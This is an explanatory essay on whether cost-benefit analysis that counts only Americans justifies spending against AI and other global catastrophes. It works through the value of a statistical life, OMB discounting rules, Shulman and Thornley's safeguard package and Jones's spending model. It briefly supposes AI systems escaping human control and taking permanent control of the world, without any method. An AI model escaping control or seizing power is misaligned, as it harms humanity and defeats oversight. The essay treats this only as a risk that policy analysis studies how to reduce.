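# Does cost-benefit analysis that counts only one country's citizens justify costly action against AI catastrophe?

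## What does a domestic-only cost-benefit test count, and how does it value lives?

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for judging whether a policy is worth what it costs. Analysts list the policy's effects, put a money value on as many as they can, and compare the gains with the losses. United States agencies have had to do this for major regulations for decades. The largest gain they count is usually fewer deaths from dirty air, car crashes or unsafe workplaces.

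A domestic-only analysis counts gains and losses only to a country's own citizens and residents. This restriction hardly matters for most regulations, such as a rule on American car seats, because they mainly protect people in the country anyway. It matters a great deal for dangers that cross borders, and most for a danger to everyone. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is such a danger, because AI systems might escape human control or help someone build a weapon, and in the worst case kill everyone. About 340 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, or 4%, live in the United States, so a US-only count of the deaths in an extinction would leave out about 96% of them.

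A domestic-only test compares the cost of prevention with the American share of the harm, which is 4% of the total, and ignores the rest. If the total loss is enormous, 4% of it can still exceed the cost of prevention. Whether it does depends heavily on the dollar value that analysts assign to each American death.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay up to $1,300 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $13 million, and removing the hazard would prevent one death on average. Economists call that $13 million the value of a statistical life (VSL). The life is "statistical" because nobody knows whose it will be. The VSL adds up many people's willingness to pay, meaning the most each would give up for a given small reduction in their own risk. It does not measure anyone's earnings or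 what a particular person would accept in exchange for certain death.

Economists estimate these sums in two main ways. One is to study wages, because dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safer jobs that need similar skills. If workers in one job run an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and earn an extra $1,300 for it, their choices imply a VSL of $13 million. Researchers compare thousands of workers and try to separate the pay for danger from the pay for education, experience and other factors. The other way is to survey people, describing a reduction in risk and asking what they would pay for it.

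Both methods have known biases. Viscusi (2024), in *Peer Review of the Proposed Update of OMB Circular A-4*, urged agencies to rely only on wage studies that use the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a federal count of deaths at work. Older wage studies measured job risks badly. They also suffered from publication selection, the tendency of researchers and journals to favor some results over others, which may have inflated the VSL by 70 to 80%. Viscusi thinks this problem is so widespread in the survey literature that surveys give no sound basis for valuing deaths. The dispute matters a lot for a rule whose benefits barely exceed its costs, but less when benefits and costs differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, because using half the official VSL would only halve the benefit.

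The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. The department adjusts the figure every year for prices and real incomes; it was $13.2 million for 2023 and $9.1 million for 2012. Other departments use it too. Houser and Sunstein (2024), in *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life*, told economists at the Department of Homeland Security that their department was using the Transportation value, then $12.5 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a lower figure of its own, roughly $11.7 million according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). A round figure of $13 million falls between the current Transportation and EPA values.

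Agencies generally apply one average VSL to the whole population, although willingness to pay for safety rises with income and peaks in middle age. Viscusi defends the practice as a way of treating all lives equally, and notes that it favors the poor because the average is 1.9 times what workers at the 10th percentile of income would pay. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued a child's life at double the adult figure, but it withdrew that guidance in a Federal Register (2026) notice in February.

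### From one life to 340 million

With a single VSL, the step from one person to a whole country is a multiplication:

**Benefit = Δp × f × N × VSL ÷ (1 + r)^t**

Δp is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe. N is the country's population, and f, the domestic fatality share, is the fraction of that population the catastrophe would kill. Analysts discount future benefits to compare them with costs today, where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the benefit.

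In an extinction, f equals 1. Before discounting, a measure that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million, or 0.0001 percentage points (pp), prevents 340 expected American deaths. At $13 million each, these come to about $4.4 billion. Calculating the benefit per citizen gives the same total, since each of the 340 million Americans gets a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of dying, which is worth $13 at this VSL.

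Analysts can also divide a measure's cost by f × N × VSL to find its break-even risk reduction, the smallest cut in probability at which the domestic benefits cover the cost. For extinction the divisor is $4.42 quadrillion, so a measure that costs $1 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 4.4 million, and one that costs $100 billion breaks even at about 23 in a million, or 0.0023pp. The break-even figure is useful because nobody can measure Δp for an AI safeguard, but people can at least argue about whether a given safeguard plausibly lowers the risk by more than 23 in a million. The divisor is more than a century of American output, which no country could pay, and this is one reason to doubt that the VSL fits extinction at all.

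The formula leaves out everyone outside the United States. The domestic benefit of the one-in-a-million cut in risk is $4.4 billion, and counting all 8.2 billion people at the American VSL would raise it to $107 billion, about 24 times as much. Analysts would usually get a smaller multiple, because they value lives in poorer countries at less than the American figure. Viscusi points out that the EPA did this in its 2022 work on the damage from carbon emissions.

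A domestic analysis can still give some weight to foreigners' welfare. Viscusi argues that if Americans care about people abroad, their altruism is itself an American benefit and should be counted, as should any reciprocal action that a US policy prompts from other governments. The economist Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, reads the research as showing that Americans will pay something for environmental benefits to foreigners, though probably less than a dollar for each dollar of benefit. At the American VSL, the foreign deaths prevented by the one-in-a-million cut are worth about $102 billion. If Americans valued preventing them at even 5% of that amount, the domestic benefit would more than double. The bare formula omits all of this, so it understates what a domestic analysis could count.

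Discounting works in the opposite direction, and its force depends on how far off the danger is. This is what happens to the $4.4 billion at three rates that have recently had official standing in the United States:

| Years until the benefit | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 10 | $3.6 billion | $3.3 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 30 | $2.4 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.6 billion |
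| 50 | $1.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.15 billion |

For a catastrophe that might come within ten years, even the highest discount rate, 7%, removes only about half the benefit of preventing it. For one 47 years away, that rate reduces the benefit as much as ignoring all foreigners does. The table somewhat overstates the effect of discounting because it holds the VSL at $13 million. Agencies raise the VSL as real incomes grow, which would offset part of the discount.

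### What US guidance now asks agencies to count

Under Circular A-4, the manual for regulatory analysis that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2003, agencies should by default focus on gains and losses to US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. The manual's main discount rates are 7% and 3% a year after inflation, and Cordes notes that it allows a rate as low as 1% in some cases. Spending programs fall under Circular A-94, a companion document from 1992 with a standard rate of 7%.

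Both documents are back in force after being briefly replaced. OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) had lowered the default discount rate to 2% and let agencies make worldwide effects their primary analysis in more circumstances. President Trump ordered it revoked on January 31, 2025, in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), and OMB reinstated the 2003 text in February. In April, OMB's director, Vought (2025), reinstated the earlier spending guidance in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*.

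People outside the present administration also support a domestic headline figure. Viscusi, who also wants agencies to publish global benefits where they are relevant, argues that statutes often name the "Nation" as the intended beneficiary and that US policy should reflect the preferences of US citizens. Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, accepts that there are cases for including foreigners in the primary analysis. But Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, objects to any rule that would let an agency impose a net loss on Americans for the benefit of other countries without telling Americans. This objection does not apply to AI safeguards that are justified by their domestic benefits alone.

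A change at the EPA in January 2026 may matter more for AI than the choice of discount rate. The agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its rules prevent by cutting fine particles and ozone, saying its past valuations were too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* quotes the agency as saying the pause will last until it is "confident enough in the modeling" to resume. The EPA told critics, in a statement carried by The Republic, that declining to monetize a health effect is different from declining to value it.

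The EPA's stated concern is about the modeling, though the evidence on fine particles comes from decades of studies of actual deaths. Nothing comparable exists for the probability of an AI catastrophe. An agency that held an AI rule to the same standard could report the costs in dollars, describe the main benefit only in words, and never use the formula. Such gaps predate the current administration. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, observes that the analyses of many major regulations lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and that some contain no benefit figures.

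### Why passing the test obliges nobody to act

President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993, which still governs US regulatory analysis, lets an agency adopt a regulation "only upon a reasoned determination" that its benefits justify its costs. This condition can block a bad rule, but it doesn't require anyone to adopt an AI safeguard, even one whose domestic benefits are many times its cost.

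Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that this one-sidedness is the main reason cost-benefit analysis has done so little about catastrophic risks. Livermore accepts that the method has faults: discounting can make distant disasters look trivial, and adding up the VSLs of the people alive at the time misses the loss of all later generations. But Livermore considers the procedure a larger problem. An agency decides what to work on, drafts a rule, analyzes it, and then sends the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the unit of OMB that reviews regulations. OIRA may push for changes, but it has little say over which rules an agency starts. That depends on lawsuits, statutes, budgets, presidential priorities and current crises, and Livermore finds no formal use of cost-benefit criteria in any of them. If an agency proposes nothing, OIRA normally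 has nothing to review. Courts can in principle order an agency to act, but the burden on those who ask is so heavy that this power has almost no practical effect.

This would do little harm if agencies always regulated as much as they could, because review would trim the excess and every worthwhile rule would still get written. One school of thought holds that agencies behave this way, but Livermore thinks that is a caricature in general and especially wrong for catastrophes. When the essay appeared, no agency had taken the lead on advanced AI as the EPA had on pollution, and it was unclear whose job it was even to notice the risk. Voters and officials reason poorly about small probabilities. National politicians also have little reason to work on global safeguards, since most of the people protected live abroad or are not yet born. Even so, Livermore thinks some of the neglected steps would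 pass a cost-benefit test with the methods agencies already use.

Under President George W. Bush, OIRA sent out a dozen "prompt letters", public requests that an agency consider some measure. Perhaps the most successful helped get trans fats labeled in food. Livermore proposes a permanent role of this kind for catastrophes, with OIRA leading a search across government for worthwhile measures, including research subsidies and new laws as well as regulations. The wider scope matters because much of what a government might do about AI is spending, and Congress sets the budgets. Circular A-94 encourages cost-benefit analysis of federal investments, but it gets far less attention than its regulatory counterpart. Robinson counted 50 public comments for the 2023 spending draft and 4,492 for the regulatory one.

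Changes since Livermore wrote have mostly strengthened the brake on new rules. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) extends OIRA review to draft rules from agencies that were historically independent of the White House. Trump's deregulation order of January 2025 also requires an agency to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it proposes a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs with savings from repeals. Yearly caps limit the total cost each agency may add. Neither the offsets nor the caps count benefits. National security rules are exempt, and OMB's director can exempt others. Without an exemption, an agency proposing an AI rule that cost $1 billion and was worth $100 billion to Americans would still have to offset the $1 billion with savings from repeals.

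## Does a US-only calculation pay for a package of safeguards?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ran a US-only test on a ten-year package of safeguards against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Using deliberately cautious inputs, they found that the package would be worth at least $646 billion to Americans and cost less than $400 billion. Only about 3% of the money goes to AI, so the package could pass even if the AI spending achieved nothing. The AI spending therefore needs its own test, and on the same inputs it appears to be better value than the package as a whole.

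In part of the paper, Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists, who are particularly concerned with how humanity's distant future goes, on what to ask of governments. Longtermists often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent vast numbers of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on this argument, since it would also justify extreme sacrifices now for minuscule cuts in risk, and voters would reject those. So they looked at how much spending ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports without it.

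According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), Richard Posner was one of the first to argue, in 2004, that cost-benefit analysis is useful for extinction risks even when estimates of probability and damage vary widely. Jason Matheny calculated in 2007 that halving this century's risk of an extinction-level asteroid strike would be worth far more than it cost. Shulman and Thornley cite both but warn against following Matheny in counting future generations among a safeguard's beneficiaries and then applying the spending thresholds of standard cost-benefit analysis. They think governments that funded everything that passed this test would spend more than most citizens would accept.

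### The calculation, step by step

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They expect the package to lower the chance of one over the next ten years by at least 0.1pp, or 1 in 1,000. The rest is multiplication:

1. World population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people kills at least 5/9 of humanity. If Americans run the same risk as everyone else, 5/9 is also the domestic fatality share.
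2. A 0.1pp cut in the chance of catastrophe then lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055pp.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
4. At $7 million per statistical life, preventing those deaths is worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Ten years of discounting at 7% a year roughly halves this, to $646 billion.

The benefits are about 1.6 times the $400 billion cost. Almost every input is unfavorable to the package, so that margin is less thin than it looks for such a speculative calculation. The $7 million figure is the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation gave for 2021, and half of what the department uses now. The 7% discount rate is the highest specified in US guidance. Shulman and Thornley also assume that the whole cost is due on the first day of the decade and that the whole benefit arrives on the last. If the benefit came halfway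 through, it would be worth about $906 billion with nothing else changed.

The calculation also leaves out several benefits. The safeguards would prevent some disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people and would protect foreigners. People might also pay more to avoid dying in a famine or plague than in a car crash. The EPA and the UK Treasury have both recommended a higher VSL for cancer deaths, which tend to be worse than accidental ones.

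Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5pp a better estimate of what the package would achieve. They also give a version with the Transportation Department's main VSL for 2021, $11.8 million, and a 3% discount rate. This is what the package is worth to Americans on each combination, with the ratio of benefits to costs in parentheses:

| Cut in ten-year risk | $7 million VSL, 7% rate | $11.8 million VSL, 3% rate |
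|---|---|---|
| 0.1pp | $646 billion (1.6) | $1.6 trillion (4) |
| 0.5pp | $3.2 trillion (8) | $8.05 trillion (20) |

The $1.6 trillion and $3.2 trillion figures do not appear in the paper but follow from its formula. Using the less cautious official inputs multiplies the benefit by about 2.5, and using the more optimistic estimate of the package's effect multiplies it by 5. So the larger part of the increase from $1.6 trillion to $20 trillion comes from the package's effect, the only input that no agency publishes and nobody has measured.

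The ratio also matters because the money could go to other disaster projects. A 2016 review by Reinhard Mechler, cited in *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, found a median ratio of about 4 to 1 across decades of studies of disaster mitigation. With the most cautious inputs, the package would pass the cost-benefit test but have a lower ratio than a typical mitigation project. With the 2021 VSL and a 3% discount rate, its ratio would be about the same as a typical project's, even if it cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points.

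Most of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley use population projections and life-expectancy statistics to calculate that Americans alive in 2025 would receive about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035. Taking 80% of $646 billion leaves about $517 billion, still more than the cost. This slightly understates the benefit to Americans alive in 2025, because the VSL is a value per life, not per life-year. People born during the decade have more years ahead of them than the average American, so they make up a smaller share of the lives saved than of the life-years. If the package works as well as Shulman and Thornley expect, even a voter who cares only about Americans already alive would gain from it.

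### Where the 0.1 percentage points come from

Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) and a later interview. Ord estimates that the next century carries a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and about a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one of these disasters is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. An American's chance of dying in one during the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

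The AI figure is the product of two guesses, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Other estimates are similar. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the existential risk from advanced AI above 10% by 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent and severe human disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and note that researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the questions changed only slightly.

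Ord's 10% also doesn't quite fit the formula. AI systems could take permanent control of the world and leave billions of people alive. That would be an existential catastrophe, but it would cause few of the deaths that the VSL is used to value. Some of the 10% should therefore be subtracted, but nobody knows how much. For pandemics, the calculation understates the risk of death, because Shulman and Thornley add nothing for an engineered disease that kills 5 billion people but lets civilization recover.

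None of these estimates appears in the five steps of the calculation, because the benefit depends on how far the risk falls, whatever level it starts from. But the starting level affects how believable the fall is. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is about an eighteenth of a 1.85% risk, which sounds modest. If the true ten-year risk were 0.2%, the package would have to remove half of it to achieve the same cut.

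Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1pp figure with a thought experiment. They imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours in 2025, which differ wherever we are uncertain about our own. If the evidence suggests a 55% chance that a Democrat wins the next presidential election, then a Democrat wins in 55% of these worlds. They claim that in at least 1 in 1,000 of the worlds, the package would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade. They call this a low bar and say that a full defense would need more space than they had.

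The thought experiment makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence. Someone who doubts that the package would cut the risk by 0.1pp will equally doubt that it would save 1 world in 1,000. A proper defense would describe the disasters each safeguard could stop and estimate how often it would stop them. On the cautious inputs, though, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06pp, so it would still pass if its true effect were a third smaller than claimed.

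### What the money buys

Shulman and Thornley itemize $319.6 billion of spending over ten years and round it up to $400 billion:

| Item | Ten-year cost |
|---|---|
| Federal pandemic preparedness | $176.4 billion |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory | $122.4 billion |
| Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Nuclear risk reduction | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

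The first line is twice the five-year, $88.2 billion request in the White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022). The largest part, $40 billion, was to develop and manufacture vaccines, treatments, tests and protective equipment. One aim was to have an effective vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, and enough doses for the whole US population within 130. Another $6.5 billion was for preparedness abroad. Foreign spending like this can pass a domestic-only test, because an outbreak that health workers contain in another country never reaches Americans. But Shulman and Thornley report that actual funding for pandemic prevention has risen little since 2019.

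The second line is for an early-warning system. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium, 2021) proposed regularly sampling rivers and sewers and sequencing the genetic material in the samples. Software would then look for fragments that become exponentially more common. Because this method doesn't require specifying a pathogen in advance, it could detect a virus that someone had engineered to escape existing tests. It could also detect invasive species early, and the consortium thinks this alone could nearly cover the system's cost. Shulman and Thornley leave that benefit out. They use an estimate of $18.4 billion to build a network covering the United States and $10.4 billion a year to run it.

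Pandemic measures make up about 94% of the itemized total. The AI money would fund research on alignment (how to get powerful AI systems to do what people intend), interpretability (what happens inside neural networks), and rules and institutions for AI. The package doesn't limit AI development, so its only cost is the budget.

The AI item is also the least detailed. The pandemic figures come from a budget request and a technical proposal, while the paper says only that AI safety and governance "might cost up to $10 billion", without listing projects or what each would achieve.

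### AI on its own

A reader could accept everything so far and still think the AI money is wasted, because the pandemic measures alone could justify the cost of the whole package. Shulman and Thornley argue that those measures are worth funding just to prevent outbreaks on the scale of Covid-19.

The paper gives no break-even for AI alone, but one can be calculated from its inputs. With a $7 million VSL, five-ninths of Americans dying and ten years of discounting at 7%, each 0.1 percentage point of risk reduction is worth $646 billion. Spending $10 billion therefore breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 1.5 in 100,000. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the threshold would fall to about 0.9 in 100,000. If the VSL were also $13 million and there were no discounting, it would be about 0.2 in 100,000.

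The AI threshold is about a fortieth of the package's 0.06pp because the AI budget is a fortieth of the $400 billion. Per dollar, AI research has to reduce risk by as much as wastewater monitoring does. But AI research has more risk to remove. On Ord's figures, AI accounts for more than half of the combined risk and receives about 3% of the money. If Ord's 10% is spread evenly over the century, the AI risk is about 1.05% per decade, and a $10 billion program pays for itself by removing 1 part in 700 of it. The whole package has to remove about 1 part in 30 of the combined risk.

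The program could meet the threshold even if it would probably fail. Suppose it had an 85% chance of achieving nothing and a 15% chance of removing a hundredth of the AI risk. On the cautious inputs, it would just about break even. With the $11.8 million VSL and the 3% rate, it would need only a 6% chance of success to break even.

Whether $10 billion of research would do even that well is a matter of judgment. One reason for optimism is that spending was so low. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year, and they welcomed $20 million in safety grants from the US National Science Foundation as a promising step. In a field that small, many of the best projects probably lack money. But the $100 million figure relies on Ord's estimate for 2020, so it is probably out of date, and the easiest gains may already have been made.

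However, ten billion dollars over ten years would be at least a tenfold increase on that level of spending, and a field cannot always find ten times as many good researchers. Some of the work might even increase the risk, because techniques that make AI systems more obedient also make them more useful, which could encourage companies to deploy them sooner. A break-even calculation can't settle these doubts, but it does show that anyone who rejects the spending must think either that the AI risk is far below Ord's estimate or that $10 billion of research would reduce it by at most one part in 700.

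### Can the package pass while parts of it fail?

Ord, whose risk estimates the paper relies on, objected in comments on a draft that cost-benefit analysis is supposed to assess each additional piece of spending. A government can split this package by type of safeguard or by the amount it spends on each. If the benefits only just exceed the costs on average, and some of the spending does much more good than the rest, the least effective spending probably costs more than it is worth. Ord guessed that a US package justified on these grounds alone would have to be notably more modest.

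Suppose the first half of the $400 billion delivers 0.08pp of the risk reduction and the second half delivers 0.02pp. On the cautious inputs, the first $200 billion buys benefits worth $517 billion, but the second buys only $129 billion worth. The full package still passes a cost-benefit test, with a net gain of $246 billion. But a government that bought only the first half would gain $317 billion, so it should not buy the second.

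Shulman and Thornley give another reason to doubt the value of later spending, which is that one safeguard can reduce the benefit of another. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and an early-warning network would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone cuts the combined risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other cuts it by only a further 0.25 points. Analysts who assessed each safeguard separately and added up the results would overstate what the package achieves.

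Thornley agreed that Ord's point was important and that a more detailed analysis would have to address it. But he replied that the average only just passes because the main calculation uses such cautious inputs, and that with more reasonable ones, it is plausible that every item would pass separately. Ord answered that future versions should then start from the more precise inputs, and the authors added the paragraph with the 0.5-percentage-point estimate and the ratio above 20.

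That reply works only if each item's effect is roughly proportional to its cost, and nobody has estimated the items' effects separately. To justify its cost, the early-warning network would have to cut the risk by about 0.019pp on the cautious inputs, or 0.008pp with the higher VSL and lower discount rate. It may well do so, but a high average for the package is weak evidence about a single item that accounts for more than a third of the cost.

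This objection is weaker against AI spending than against the pandemic measures, because the case for AI spending never depended on the package's average. But it still applies within the $10 billion for AI. To be worth spending, the last $1 billion has to cut the risk by a further 1.5 in a million, even though researchers will already have spent the first $9 billion on more promising work. An unsure government could start with $1 billion or $2 billion and check the results before spending more.

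Ord also objected that cost-benefit analysts usually frown on speculative estimates that drive large spending decisions. Thornley accepted that this was a major problem but noted that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That is fair, though officials may doubt that the estimates are unbiased when they come from people who want the spending.

### A measure too expensive for one country

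Shulman and Thornley show the limit of a US-only test with a hypothetical safeguard that would cost $1 trillion and cut the ten-year risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it would be worth $646 billion to Americans, so the United States should not buy it alone. It could still be worth buying for a group of countries that split the cost, because a lower risk of global catastrophe is a global public good, and every member gets the full reduction in risk whatever it pays.

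They do not work out how to divide the cost among countries, but their formula shows how little the others would need to value a statistical life to justify paying a share. If the United States paid $600 billion, its benefits would exceed its payment by $46 billion. The other countries would pay the remaining $400 billion and have about 4.3 million fewer expected deaths among their 7.9 billion people. After the same discounting, they would break even if they valued a statistical life at about $180,000 on average, which is under 3% of the cautious American figure.

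Whether the United States should buy the package alone also depends on the cautious assumptions. With a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the same 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth $1.6 trillion to Americans, so the United States should pay the full $1 trillion if nobody else will contribute.

Ord doubted that the argument could rely much on coalitions, since international agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when they benefit everyone involved. Thornley replied with the example of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, it succeeded partly because American analysts had found that cutting these chemicals was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone, and more worthwhile if others joined. The same is true of the $400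 billion package, if it works as expected, and might be true of the $10 billion for AI. On the cautious inputs, the United States would lose $354 billion by adopting the $1 trillion measure alone, so it would need commitments from other countries before starting.

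## What share of its income would a self-interested United States spend?

Shulman and Thornley tested a package with a fixed price, while *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how large the budget should be. Jones, an economist at Stanford, concluded that Americans could justify spending at least 1% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) each year to reduce the risk, even if they placed no value on future generations. In his main scenario, the best share is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

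Those shares look much too high. The model seems to compare the cost of one year's spending with the safety gained from ten years' spending. With that corrected, the main scenario justifies no spending, although a 5% risk of extinction would still justify spending about 8% of GDP a year. A smaller budget could pass a cost-benefit test even at a low risk if the first few billion dollars achieve far more than later ones, but nobody has measured their effect.

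Jones's chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research volume follows a working paper from March 2025. The two abstracts reach the same conclusion. Their only substantive difference is the period over which many experts see a serious risk, which Jones changed from the next decade to "the next decade or two". The working paper sets out the model in full, and Jones repeated its results in slides from August 2025.

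### The Covid benchmark

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. Jones points out that many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If giving up 4% of GDP was a sensible response to Covid, spending a similar share to reduce the risk from AI might be sensible too.

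Jones treats this comparison as only suggestive, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. It also implies smaller sums than the rest of his paper. GDP per American is about $85,000, so 4% of it is $3,400. Paying that to remove a 0.3% risk of death works out to about $1.1 million per life saved, a ninth of the $10 million that Jones uses elsewhere. Age may explain part of the gap, since Covid mostly killed old people. At the same price per life, removing a 1% risk from AI would be worth about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade.

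The larger sums come from the VSL, though Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that it is the right measure for extinction. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. People could spread that cost over many years, because the VSL covers a person's whole remaining life. If the danger is two decades away, spreading $100,000 over that time comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. In a 2020 paper on Covid, Jones and two colleagues used the same reasoning to find that society would give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a disease that killed 0.44% of people.

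But $100,000 is the price of removing the whole 1% risk. Real safeguards would remove only part of it, and each additional dollar would probably remove less than the last. Jones built his model to find the point at which people should stop spending.

### The choice between consumption and safety

A typical American in the model has an income, y, and divides it between consumption, c, and mitigation, x. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

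**u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V, where c + x = y**

Here u(c) is the well-being, or utility, the person gets from consumption now. δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as spending rises, so 1 − δ(x) is the chance of surviving. V is the utility of the rest of the person's life after the danger has passed, and β discounts it at about 1% a year. The danger arrives once, after T years, and T is ten in the main scenario.

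This sum excludes foreigners and future generations, so it is a strict form of domestic-only analysis. The model also takes the arrival of AI as given, so mitigation costs money but doesn't slow AI down. Jones had examined the trade-off involved in slowing AI in an earlier paper.

The best budget is the one at which the last dollar does equal good in either use:

**u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V**

The left side is the utility a person loses by consuming one dollar less. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much one more dollar lowers the probability of extinction, and β · V is the value of survival. As long as the right side is larger, people gain by moving another dollar from consumption to safety.

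To get a number out of this, Jones has to specify how quickly spending lowers the risk. He assumes this curve:

**δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · exp(−αNx)**

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the fraction of it that money can remove. The first term, (1 − φ)δ₀, is therefore the risk that remains whatever people spend. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α sets how fast their total spending wears down the removable part. The exponential term starts at 1 and falls toward zero, quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

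Since α is hard to picture, Jones sets it with another number, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that a whole year's GDP would eliminate. The two are linked by αN = −T · ln(1 − ξ). These are his main values, with the ranges that he uses later in simulations:

| Input | Main value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without mitigation (δ₀) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Fraction that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
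| Fraction of that removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the main parameter values, spending a full year's GDP on safety cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5%.

### From 40% of GDP to 15.8%

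Jones first gives an approximate answer for s, the share of GDP to spend each year. With income set to 1, it is:

**s ≈ WTP − 1 ÷ (ξT)**

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most that people would pay to remove all the removable risk. Consumption per American was about $56,000 in 2023, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. The average American is about 40 and has 40 years left, but will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones scales the $10 million down to $7.5 million. After discounting, that is about 120 years of consumption. Removing half of a 1% risk of losing it is worth 0.6 years of consumption, or 60% of a year's GDP, since the model treats GDP and consumption as the same thing. The second term adjusts for how well the spending works. With ξ at one half and T at ten, it subtracts 20 percentage points, which leaves 40% of GDP.

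Jones warns that 40% is too large for the approximation to hold, and the exact answer is much lower for two reasons. First, the approximate formula understates how fast the returns diminish. Ten years of spending at 40% would add up to four years' GDP, and since each year's GDP halves the removable risk, about 94% of it would be gone and the last dollars would reduce it very little. Correcting for this alone lowers the share to about 21%. Second, the formula leaves out the fact that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. In Jones's utility function, an extra dollar is worth 2.8 times as much to people after they give up 40% of their consumption. Correcting for both lowers the share to 15.8%, which removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves 0.67%.

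Jones then changes one input at a time:

| Change from the main scenario | Best share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
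| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
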